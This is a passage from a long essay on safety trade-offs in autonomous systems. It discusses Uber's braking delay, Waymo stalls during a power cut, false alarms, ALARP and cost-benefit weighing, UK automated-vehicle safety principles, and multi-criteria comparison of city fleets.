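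Removing the delay would not have let the car stop in time. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. It needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's maximum braking of 7 m/s², so the rule against hard braking in unavoidable collisions would still have applied. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate braking within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, compared with about 23 mph under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash. Each setting made the ride smoother, but together they left the car almost unable to brake in an emergency it recognised late.

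The delay also depended on an attentive operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then combined the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining operator, and that Uber rarely checked whether operators followed its procedures. So one decision made for efficiency weakened the backup that another relied on. Someone assessing each decision separately for a safety case could easily have missed this.

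After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay, checking the effect as it went, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the delay was never needed, because Uber had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and was testing on a one-mile loop.

Another of Uber's changes avoided the conflict. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it allows for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the woman. From that distance, a steady deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of what Uber counted as an emergency, would have stopped the car. Better prediction lets a car brake earlier and more gently, so developers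 have less reason to trade one error for another.

### Braking for something that isn't there

False alarms still matter because, as Borg and colleagues recognised, a needless emergency stop can kill. SMIRK always brakes at full power, and the driver behind may be in the most danger. If both cars brake equally hard, that driver avoids a collision only if the gap between the cars, in seconds, is at least as long as his or her reaction time, and many drivers follow more closely than that.

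SMIRK's requirements allow a false detection in 0.1% of images. The network processes images of an object for up to four seconds before a predicted collision, or about 40 images, and a single detection that the monitor accepts can trigger the brakes. If errors in successive images are independent, the car would brake needlessly for about one harmless object in 25. If the radar also reported 1,000 harmless objects in the car's path for every pedestrian the car was about to hit, SMIRK could meet its limit and still brake needlessly about 40 times for each time it braked for a person.

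Clustered errors reduce needless braking, although they make missed detections more dangerous. If the network misjudged each object either in every image or in none, the car would brake needlessly for one harmless object in 1,000 instead of one in 25. A limit on errors per image is therefore as poor a guide to needless braking as it is to missed pedestrians. A requirement for false braking should instead limit needless stops per hour or per kilometre, which a driver behind would also find easier to understand.

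### Driverless cars that stop and wait

A driverless car that is unsure what to do usually stops. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

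Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, a total of at least 53 hours. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The company points out that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

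A backlog like this can develop suddenly. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 1,200 an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly. At 1,500, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes. A check that adds little delay on a normal day can block intersections when many cars need it at once.

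Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if each car is handled separately. The York guidance has a similar limit. Hawkins and colleagues wrote SACE for an individual system, and it does not explicitly cover the additional risks when several systems work together. Even if a safety case correctly shows that waiting for confirmation is safe for one Waymo car, that conclusion may not apply to 829 of them in a power cut.

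Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they request confirmation less often. This should reduce needless stops, but it also removes a human check at intersections without working signals. Waymo does not report how often staff had answered that a car should not proceed. That figure would show how much safety the checks had provided.

Stopped cars can delay people in urgent need of help. A Waymo representative told the regulator that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The later filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services, including cars that blocked ambulances or drove into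 active emergency scenes. It called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that the scenes are rare edge cases. After similar incidents, Texas introduced rules requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

A comparison of crash rates would miss all of this harm. If a stopped car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the car's safety record stays the same because the car did not crash. Developers who treat needless stops only as an efficiency problem will therefore fail to count some deaths.

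A stopped car can also cause a crash. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis froze in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. According to Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped taxis. A safety case that relies on stopping as the recovery action needs evidence about where the car will stop and what traffic is likely to approach from behind.

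### Alarms that people stop answering

In hospitals, false alarms do harm mainly by taking up staff attention. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate. At one setting, it warns of 16 of the 20 and raises false alarms for 98 of the others. At a more sensitive setting, it warns of 18 but raises 196 false alarms. The second setting looks safer because it misses two patients instead of four.

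Whether the more sensitive setting is safer depends on how often staff act on its alarms. If they act on 95% of alarms at the first setting, about 15.2 of the patients who need help will get it. If the extra false alarms at the second, more sensitive setting reduce that rate to 80%, the number falls to 14.4. The second setting helps more patients only if staff act on more than about 84% of its alarms. These figures are invented, but any hospital could measure its own response rate and do the same calculation.

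The insulin pump in SACE raises this problem too. When it loses its connection to the patient's records, it holds its infusion rate constant and staff have to step in. If 30 pumps on a ward each lost their connection twice a day, staff would face 60 interruptions a day. If nearly all the connections returned within a minute without help, staff would learn to wait, even when a patient's blood sugar was falling. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on how rarely the connection fails, and a more reliable connection would both save work and protect patients. SACE covers only work done before a system enters service, so someone has to check separately, once the pumps are in use, whether staff still respond.

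Aviation engineers call a warning a *nuisance alert* when the system is working as designed but the crew doesn't need the warning. Pai's warning system for taxiing pilots confirms a No Entry sign after six detections in 12 images. Including false detections shows the trade-off between missed signs and needless warnings. Suppose that the network misses a sign in 10% of images, as Pai allows, and reports a nonexistent one in 5%. The next table is based on 15 minutes of taxiing at ten images a second, with independent errors. It includes only non-overlapping sets of 12 images, so the real number of needless warnings would be somewhat higher.

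| Detections needed in 12 images | Signs missed | Taxi journeys with a needless warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 7 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2,700 |

Pai's limit is one missed sign in 5,000, and requiring seven detections would exceed it. Requiring five would miss the fewest signs, but the crew would get a needless warning on one journey in seven. They might then brake hard on a taxiway unnecessarily or stop trusting the system.

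Distrust of the warnings would be dangerous because, at top taxiing speed, confirming the sign may leave the aircraft only just enough distance to stop. If a pilot who has seen many needless warnings takes one more second to check this one, the aircraft would stop about 15 metres past the sign.

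## Fixing a safety limit or weighing risk against benefit

Pai fixes a limit on risk and then looks for a workable design within it. That limit rules out requiring seven detections to confirm a runway sign, no matter how many needless warnings this would prevent. An engineer who instead weighed the two kinds of error against each other would accept more risk for a large enough benefit, and might choose seven if needless braking on taxiways did enough harm.

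Let *B*(*x*) be the yearly benefit of a design *x*, in money, and let *R*(*x*) be its expected number of deaths a year. Someone who fixes a limit *d* will

maximise *B*(*x*) subject to *R*(*x*) ≤ *d*.

Someone who weighs risk against benefit will

maximise *B*(*x*) − *λ* × *R*(*x*),

where *λ* is the benefit that would just make up for one more death.

People who favour a limit think that everyone exposed to a risk deserves the same protection, however much others would gain from a lower standard. Aviation regulators, for example, permit the same failure rate however profitable the route is. People who favour weighing risk against benefit reply that a limit is arbitrary until someone has compared its costs with its benefits. They add that money spent on a tiny reduction in one risk might prevent more deaths if spent elsewhere. *The Green Book 2026*, the British Treasury's guide for officials,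 applies this approach to public spending and recommends estimating the costs and benefits to society in money wherever possible.

### When the two approaches agree

The table describes an invented shuttle service that could run at any of four top speeds.

| Top speed | Yearly benefit | Expected deaths a year | Benefit minus £3 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | £400,000 | 0.01 | £370,000 |
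| 30 km/h | £700,000 | 0.05 | £550,000 |
| 40 km/h | £900,000 | 0.15 | £450,000 |
| 50 km/h | £1,000,000 | 0.30 | £100,000 |

An operator with a limit of 0.1 deaths a year would choose 30 km/h, and so would one who prices a death at £3 million, or at any other figure between £2 million and £7.5 million. The first operator may never have thought about a price, but refusing to go from 30 to 40 km/h means giving up £200,000 a year to prevent 0.1 deaths, which makes sense only if preventing a death is worth at least £2 million. Every limit implies a price on harm in this way, and *λ* is that price. If the speed could vary continuously, *λ* would be the benefit lost per unit of tightening the limit.

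A design chosen by weighing risk against benefit is always the best one under a limit equal to its own risk, because any design with more benefit and no more risk would have scored higher. The reverse, that every design chosen under a limit could also be chosen by weighing, holds only if each extra unit of risk adds less benefit than the one before. Suppose the benefit at 30 km/h were only £450,000. At any price below £4.5 million per death, 40 km/h would score higher than 30 km/h, and at any price above £1.25 million, 20 km/h would. Weighing would therefore not select 30 km/h at any price, although it would still be the best choice under a limit of 0.1.

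The two approaches also lead to different decisions when circumstances change. If passengers came to value the original service twice as much, an operator who prices a death at £3 million would switch to 40 km/h and accept three times as many deaths, whereas a limit would keep the shuttle at 30. Weighing alone therefore protects people too little when someone else stands to gain a lot. Now suppose a sensor costing £10,000 a year would halve the deaths at 30 km/h. At £3 million per death it is worth £75,000 a year, so an operator who weighs risk against benefit would buy it. An operator with only a limit has no reason to, because the shuttle already complies, so a limit alone requires too little when safety is cheap.

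### Rewards and penalties in training

Developers who use reinforcement learning have to choose something like *λ* before training starts, because they set the rewards and penalties the system learns from. If a simulated car earns one point per kilometre and loses 10,000 points per collision, training will favour any change that gains more than 10,000 kilometres for each extra collision.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, warn that an "overly-protective" choice of reward and cost could remove most of the benefit of using a reinforcement learning system, while one that is too liberal could greatly increase the risk. They give no method for finding the right penalty. They also think excessive constraints could make a system less safe, because without them it might learn ways to reduce risk that no person would have thought of.

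Their outline of a safety case is closer to fixing a safety limit. The case is an argument that the system is in a safe configuration, can change to another one safely, or can move safely into a fail-safe state. Each of these should guarantee a minimum level of safety, even if the system becomes less useful. A well-chosen penalty can't guarantee this minimum, because training maximises an average, and enough small rewards can outweigh a rare disaster. Developers can instead fix the permitted collision rate and raise the penalty during training until the system stays within that rate in simulation. They would still need separate evidence that it does so on the road.

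### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines a fixed limit on risk with weighing risk against benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, set out the limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. As a guideline, a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

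The risk of death on British roads falls in the middle region. The RAC Foundation's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives 1,602 deaths in 2024, about 1 for every 40,000 people.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner must put the risk on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it on the other, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse a safety measure only if there is a gross disproportion between the two. As a formula, a measure is required unless

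cost > *k* × value of the harm prevented,

where *k* is the *disproportion factor*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets *k* at 1, and the paper *ALARP—What does it really mean?* sets out to resolve the conflict between this and the gross disproportion test. In the terms used above, ALARP multiplies *λ* by *k*.

No court or regulator has fixed *k*. HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion is gross, but it reports some rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The factor rises with the risk because, as a court said in a passage HSE quotes, the greater the risk, the less weight should be given to cost. So *λ* is not constant here, and it is lower for the remaining harm when a developer's product is already fairly safe.

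HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also rules out using the calculation to justify an intolerable risk or excuse evidently poor engineering. The calculation can't be used to avoid established good practice either, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. Driverless cars have little established practice, so more of their ALARP arguments will probably depend on the calculation.

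The checklist includes an example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk for the plant's 25-year life would be worth £9,283. HSE thinks a company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, so the limit here might be about £93,000. The sum is small because the explosion is very unlikely. If the explosion could be three times as likely as the company estimates, the limit would triple, and a quotation of £150,000 would not be a compelling reason to refuse the safety measure.

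### A second sensor for a driverless fleet

The same test applies to a fleet of 2,000 driverless cars that together drive 100 million miles a year. Suppose they are involved in 2 deaths per billion miles, which is well below the British average of 4.7 and amounts to 0.2 deaths a year. An additional sensor on each car would halve the number of deaths and cost £300 per car per year, or £600,000 for the fleet.

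HSE values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in its checklist. The figure dates from 2003, although HSE last updated the page in 2024. Prices and incomes have risen a lot since 2003, so the last row of the table doubles the figure as a rough correction. HSE also requires companies to count prevented injuries. British roads had about 17 serious and 62 slight injuries for each death in 2024, and the second and third rows assume that the sensor prevents injuries in the same proportion.

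| What the calculation includes | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at 2003 values | £134,000 | 4.5 |
| Deaths and injuries, at 2003 values | £171,000 | 3.5 |
| Deaths and injuries, at twice the 2003 values | £342,000 | 1.8 |

Under a limit set at the average human death rate, the company doesn't have to fit the sensor. The sensor also fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its cost exceeds its benefit in every row. Under ALARP, the company must fit it whichever row is right if the factor is 10, but with a factor of 2 it must do so only if the last row is right.

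A company that used the old value and left out injuries could therefore wrongly reject the sensor. The choice of factor matters even more and is a matter of judgement, so it's not surprising that ORR, the British rail regulator, found that the rail industry tests reasonable practicability inconsistently. A safety case that relies on ALARP should show the value, the factor and the range of results, so that a reviewer can see which of them determines the decision.

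### Trading capability for risk

Lower speeds and extra checks reduce what a system can do, and people disagree about how far that loss can count under ALARP. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, say that the principle "does not consider benefits outside the safety domain". Their example is software that detects intruders on a computer network. It improves security, but it needs frequent updates, which make the system's safety harder to demonstrate. On their reading, the added security can't justify the added safety risk under ALARP.

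This seems too strict as a general rule. HSE's checklist allows a company to count continuing production losses when a safety measure slows operations. For the shuttle, reducing the top speed from 40 to 30 km/h is such a measure, and the lost income is part of its cost. The calculation can therefore include capability lost to a safety measure. However, HSE counts only costs that fall on the company. If half of the £200,000 lost by slowing down is passengers' time and doesn't affect fares, HSE would count £100,000, while *The Green Book* would count the full amount. The shuttle's operator would therefore find it harder to defend the higher speed under ALARP than a transport ministry would in a social cost-benefit analysis.

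Menon and Alexander also distinguish systems that replace an existing service from those that provide a new one. People can already travel by car, so a driverless car has to compete with human drivers on safety. In a remote region without doctors, an autonomous diagnostic system may be the only source of diagnosis, so the harm from its mistakes has to be compared with the harm from having no diagnosis. Both sides of this comparison concern patients' health, so it doesn't trade safety for efficiency.

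### Rival meanings of "acceptably safe"

A limit has to be set somewhere, and for driverless cars there are several candidates. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three of them:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through his or her own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

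According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who replied agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. In 2022, the Commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard, rather than choosing one themselves.

The first and third candidates can differ widely, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, using invented shares, that such drivers covered 5% of the miles and accounted for 40% of the deaths. The British average is 4.7 deaths per billion miles, so the rate for everyone else would be about 3.0. A car could then beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person.

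Regulators in the United States and the European Union mainly use a different criterion, the *absence of unreasonable risk*, which doesn't require a comparison with human drivers. A car that is safer than most drivers overall can still have one unreasonably dangerous feature. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs. This makes the criterion more demanding in one way, but someone still has to define "unreasonable", much as someone has to define "gross" under ALARP.

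### The British safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them.

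The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. ITS UK, an industry association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The full regulatory framework should be in place by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

The draft sets the standard as that of a careful and competent driver and describes it through ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Department rejected a numerical target because it expects early fleets to be too small to show whether they have met one, and because crash statistics arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. A fleet would indeed have to drive about 640 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below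 the British average, but a target for injury crashes would need far fewer miles. Without any number, it is also hard to tell how an engineer could derive a detector's permitted miss rate from the principles.

The Department decided against a higher standard because it would probably delay deployment and the expected safety benefits. The government therefore set its limit by weighing risk against benefit. This is consistent with having a limit, which can settle thousands of later decisions that nobody would want to weigh one by one. But anyone who disagrees with the forecast of benefits has a reason to disagree with the limit. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and some because they doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

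### Koopman's objections to a single comparison

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that driverless cars must cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but they think that meeting this requirement is not enough to make a car acceptably safe.

One of their objections is that a new robotaxi in good weather on city streets would look safe compared with an average that includes country roads, snow and twelve-year-old cars. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. The British draft partly meets this objection by requiring a comparison with unimpaired, undistracted drivers in comparable places and circumstances.

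However, the draft doesn't specify how the cars in the comparison are equipped, which raises another objection. Suppose a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking and a computer driver to the same car. The brakes might prevent more crashes than the computer driver causes, so the car has fewer crashes than average even though switching off the computer driver would make it safer. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automated driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. The remedy is to compare the computer driver with a human driver in the same model of car, which manufacturers could do more easily than outsiders.

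They also object that a good overall record doesn't excuse negligence. A person who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty after killing someone by running a red light, and they want to hold a computer driver to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. This is a strong argument about liability, but it is less clear that it should decide whether a car may go on the road. If a fleet prevented 100 deaths a year and caused one by running a red light, withdrawing it would lead to 99 more deaths a year. The better response would be to hold the manufacturer liable, require a repair and restrict the cars in the meantime. ALARP would usually lead to the same repair, since fixing a known software fault costs little compared with a death.

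### Claiming both in one safety case

Some safety researchers want a safety case to make two separate claims, that the system meets a fixed numerical target and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A traffic-sign reader that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong may be the best that anyone can practicably build and still be too dangerous for a driverless car, so the ALARP claim isn't enough. It is still needed because a fixed target becomes too easy to meet as the technology improves.

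One example is an automated vehicle that moves goods around a factory. A forklift driver can go ahead when a person on foot sees the truck and waves it through. To do the same, the automated vehicle needs a learned component that recognises the gesture, and the dangerous mistake is detecting a signal that nobody gave. The target is at most one such mistake in *N* cases, where *N* comes from a comparison with human operators. The developers must also keep the chance of wrongly concluding that the component meets this target below 1 in 10,000. If *N* were 10,000, they would need about 92,000 test cases without a mistake.

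Different evidence supports the two claims. Tests on fresh data show whether the component meets the target, but they don't support the ALARP claim because the developers don't use them to improve the component. Records of how they built and analysed the component support the ALARP claim. For example, developers would keep searching for better training settings as long as the search brought reasonable improvements. Writing the specification and monitoring the vehicle in use support both claims.

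The target is the clearer half of this argument. Under the ALARP half, developers can stop when further work would reduce risk too little to justify the effort, but they have no direct way to judge when that is. They can see that another week of work raises a test score by 0.1 percentage points, but they can't say whether the week was worthwhile until someone estimates how many injuries the improvement would prevent. They need a linking argument from test scores to injuries as much as they need one for the target.

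### When different people bear the risk

All the calculations so far add up harm regardless of who suffers it. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but Goodall thinks it may still be unacceptable.

Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that several designs can all have an overall risk that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) but distribute it differently, so ALARP does not determine which to choose. For example, a more sensitive detector shifts risk from pedestrians to the people in the car behind. The paper lists ten *risk profiles*, or policies for choosing among such designs, including one that gives priority to severe accidents and another that gives priority to a particular group, such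 as children.

Two of the profiles concern fairness. Suppose human drivers cause 6 pedestrian deaths and 4 occupant deaths per billion miles, and a developer can prevent 4 of the 10. Under "fairness in improvement", each group's risk falls by the same amount, to 4 for pedestrians and 2 for occupants. Under "fairness in outcome", the developer reduces the higher risk first, and both groups end at 3. In their 2018 paper, Menon and Alexander say that the first policy roughly preserves the proportions between risks, but preserving them would require equal percentage reductions, to 3.6 and 2.4. Neither policy makes anyone worse off here, so both avoid the problem in Goodall's example.

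Whether a gain for some people can justify a loss to others depends a lot on whether they are different people. Of the 1,602 people who died on British roads in 2024, 692 were in cars. If driverless cars halved those deaths and raised all others by 10%, there would be 346 fewer deaths among car occupants and 91 more among everyone else. Someone who often travels by car and sometimes walks would probably be safer overall and might accept the exchange, but someone who can't afford to use the cars and walks everywhere would only face more risk. Menon and Alexander want developers to publish such choices so that people can consent to the risks they bear, but a pedestrian who objects can hardly avoid the cars.

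It helps to ask how many more people would die if the transfer were avoided. Suppose Goodall's car had an alternative setting that saved 850 occupants and killed no additional pedestrians. Choosing it would mean 50 more deaths overall. Someone who counts all deaths equally would reject it, while someone who gives a death imposed on a pedestrian more than 1.5 times the weight of an occupant's would choose it. HSE's limits are a precedent for treating people differently, since they are ten times stricter for the public than for workers. The alternative seems better to me if the pedestrians gain nothing from the cars, but it would be much harder to defend if it meant 500 more deaths instead of 50.

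A separate limit for each group would protect pedestrians without anyone having to choose a weight. But the result depends on how finely one divides road users into groups, because almost any change to a car's software makes somebody slightly less safe. The Department for Transport seems undecided about this. Its consultation document says better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users, while the draft principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk. Goodall's car would fail under the first wording, but under the second its developer could argue that 100 deaths were proportionate to 1,000 lives saved.

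## Arguing for a trade-off among several concerns

The trade-off for Goodall's driverless car is between some deaths and others, so people who disagree about it can at least use the same unit. Many design decisions also affect things that aren't measured in deaths, such as carbon emissions or whether wheelchair users can travel when they want to. Some safety researchers, many of them at York, think engineers should argue for such trade-offs openly and keep the argument beside the safety case, where others can challenge it.

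### A separate argument for the trade-off

A system may have to be secure, fast and easy to maintain as well as safe. Despotou and Kelly, in *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*, argue that these attributes affect one another, and so reject writing a separate argument for each and putting them all under a claim that the system is acceptably dependable. In civil aviation, for example, safety often conflicts with availability, since an aircraft that stays on the ground whenever a sensor reading looks doubtful will fly less. Separate arguments could each be convincing even if no design satisfied them all.

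One proposal is to add a module that argues for the trade-off. The modules for safety, security and speed all cite it as context, so the safety claim becomes that the system is acceptably safe given the security and speed it offers. Such a module would have been a natural place for Waymo to consider what would happen if hundreds of cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at once.

Despotou and Kelly (2006), in *An Argument Based Approach for Assessing Design Alternatives and Facilitating Trade-offs*, present a method for comparing designs. Engineers break each requirement down into detailed goals, assess how each design affects those goals and look for the "least worse acceptable compromise". They may compromise a goal if the benefit outweighs the loss and the goal stays within a range the stakeholders (everyone with an interest in the system) can accept. Despotou and Kelly describe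 the method as an extension of ALARP, which covers only safety and its cost.

Keeping every goal within an acceptable range means setting a limit for each attribute. Judging whether the benefit outweighs the loss is harder, because the two have no common unit. People still make that judgement, but the method requires them to write down their reasons.

### Scores and weights

The usual alternative is to give each concern a weight. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, stakeholders compare concerns in pairs on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. Despotou and Kelly object that the weights come without reasons and that the method assumes the concerns are independent.

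*Systematic approaches to understanding and evaluating design trade-offs* (Bate, 2008) largely meets the first objection. Bate uses GSN to break objectives down until each has a measure, records the reasons and assumptions along the way, and combines the measures, for instance in a weighted sum. A computer can then search for the design with the best score. This suits the paper's example of allocating tasks within a computer system, because a single team can probably agree on the weights. Agreement is much less likely when some people gain from a design and others lose.

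A score also depends on the method used to calculate it. Kujawski, in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compares several widely used methods and finds that they can rank the same alternatives differently, even when there is no uncertainty about the alternatives.

In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) call concerns such as safety and air quality incommensurable because people measure them in different units. That reason seems too weak, since people trade money for time every day, and under the British Treasury's guide officials should express most of these effects in pounds. A better reason is that people disagree about how much of one concern is worth giving up for another. Some losses may also be matters of right. If a new bus service leaves disabled people unable to travel alone, shorter journeys for everyone else may not make up for it, however highly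 we value the time saved.

### The ethics assurance argument

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023), in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, extend the safety case to cover whether using a system is ethically acceptable. They consider it acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system.

The argument uses four principles from medical ethics: benefit, avoidance of harm, autonomy (people's ability to live by their own reasons) and justice. The parts on the first three each produce a table of the system's effects on every group. The part on justice uses all three tables to argue that the overall distribution of these effects is fair. A supporting argument about transparency is meant to give people enough information to judge the rest.

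Under the justice argument, no group may bear risk without benefit, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must receive compensation. A robotaxi service, for example, might have to retrain the taxi drivers it replaces. If the developers cannot remove an unfair combination of risk and benefit, Porter and colleagues think the system should not be used. The developers must next check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Specialists then discuss the remaining trade-offs with the affected groups or with representatives those groups trust.

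*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects the ethics assurance argument to the York guidance on systems (SACE) and components (AMLAS). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The ethics argument is at the top, with SACE below it and AMLAS at the bottom. The ethics argument provides a place to agree on what "sufficiently safe" means, which SACE takes as given. But Porter and colleagues leave open how much remaining risk is tolerable, so the people using the framework still have to decide that.

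### Three fleets for a city

McDermid and colleagues apply the ethics argument to an invented city that wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with an autonomous electric service. Its passengers travel 250,000 kilometres a day between them. The council considers three fleets:

- Fleet A has 250 two-seat and 250 four-seat vehicles that passengers call on demand.
- Fleet B has half as many of each, plus 25 buses on fixed routes.
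- Fleet C has 175 shared shuttles with eight seats each.

The table gives the main results. A plus sign means an improvement on the current buses, a minus sign means a loss, and a double sign means a large change. A blue badge is a British parking permit for disabled people.

| Concern | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre | 45 g | 87 g | 46 g |
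| Access for lone travellers | ++ | + | no change |
| Access for large families | −− | − | + |
| Access for families with a pushchair | − | − | + |
| Access for blue-badge holders | −− | −− | no change |
| Access for over-60s with free travel | ++ | ++ | + |
| Autonomy of lone travellers | ++ | + | − |
| Autonomy of blue-badge holders | −− | − | − |
| Jobs for bus drivers | −− | − | −− |

No fleet is best on every concern. Fleet C is the safest and the best for families, but lone travellers have to share with strangers. Fleet A gives lone travellers a vehicle to themselves, but a family of five has to split up. Fleet B protects the most drivers' jobs but comes last on safety and carbon.

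Fleet B's carbon figure is an average over its small vehicles and its buses:

(150,000 × 45 g + 100,000 × 150 g) / 250,000 = 87 g.

If the government set a limit of 50 g, the council would have to reject Fleet B. A limit of 100 g would keep it in consideration, even though its buses alone exceed that. McDermid and colleagues use both figures only as illustrations, but they show that a number chosen elsewhere can remove an option before the council discusses it. (The 45 g for two-seaters is probably a slip, since 60 g per kilometre divided among 1.5 passengers is 40 g. Correcting it lowers Fleet B's average by only a gram or two.)

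Several limits together can have an unintended effect. McDermid and colleagues suggest that someone might judge Fleet C unacceptable because a lone traveller cannot choose who else gets in, especially late at night. If the 50 g limit also applied, only Fleet A would be left, and it is the worst of the three for large families and disabled passengers.

The safety ranks are the weakest part of the example. They come from crash-test scores for each type of vehicle, where the shuttle scores 73% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists and the bus 18%. These scores measure how badly a crash would hurt people, but give little information about how often the vehicles would crash or how well their software detects a pedestrian. The ranks also don't account for how far each fleet drives. If two-seaters and four-seaters carry equal shares of the small vehicles' passenger-kilometres, Fleet A drives about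 146,000 km a day and Fleet B about 92,500 km. Fleet B could therefore injure fewer people than Fleet A despite its lower rank.

A single score would also hide a choice about how to weigh the groups. Suppose the council converts the access ratings into numbers from −2 to +2. If every group counts equally, Fleet C scores 3 and the other two score −1 each. Now suppose every passenger counts equally instead, and 60% are lone travellers, 20% are over-60s, 10% are in families with a pushchair, and large families and blue-badge holders make up 5% each. With these invented shares, Fleet A scores 1.3 and Fleet C only 0.35. The council has to decide whether a loss should count for less when it falls on a small group, and it can see that question more easily in the table than in a total.

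Seeing the losses also prompts changes to the design. McDermid and colleagues suggest offering bus drivers retraining, letting blue-badge holders continue to drive into the centre, and adding some small vehicles for lone travellers to the shuttle fleet. On the published figures, 100 two-seaters could replace 35 of the 175 shuttles with almost no change in carbon. This would raise the fleet's daily driving from 50,000 km to about 73,000 km and probably its cost, which the example leaves out.

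### When people still disagree

A redesign may not satisfy everyone. If the city can't afford the two-seaters, lone travellers may still prefer Fleet A and large families Fleet C, and the tables don't determine whose preference should take priority.

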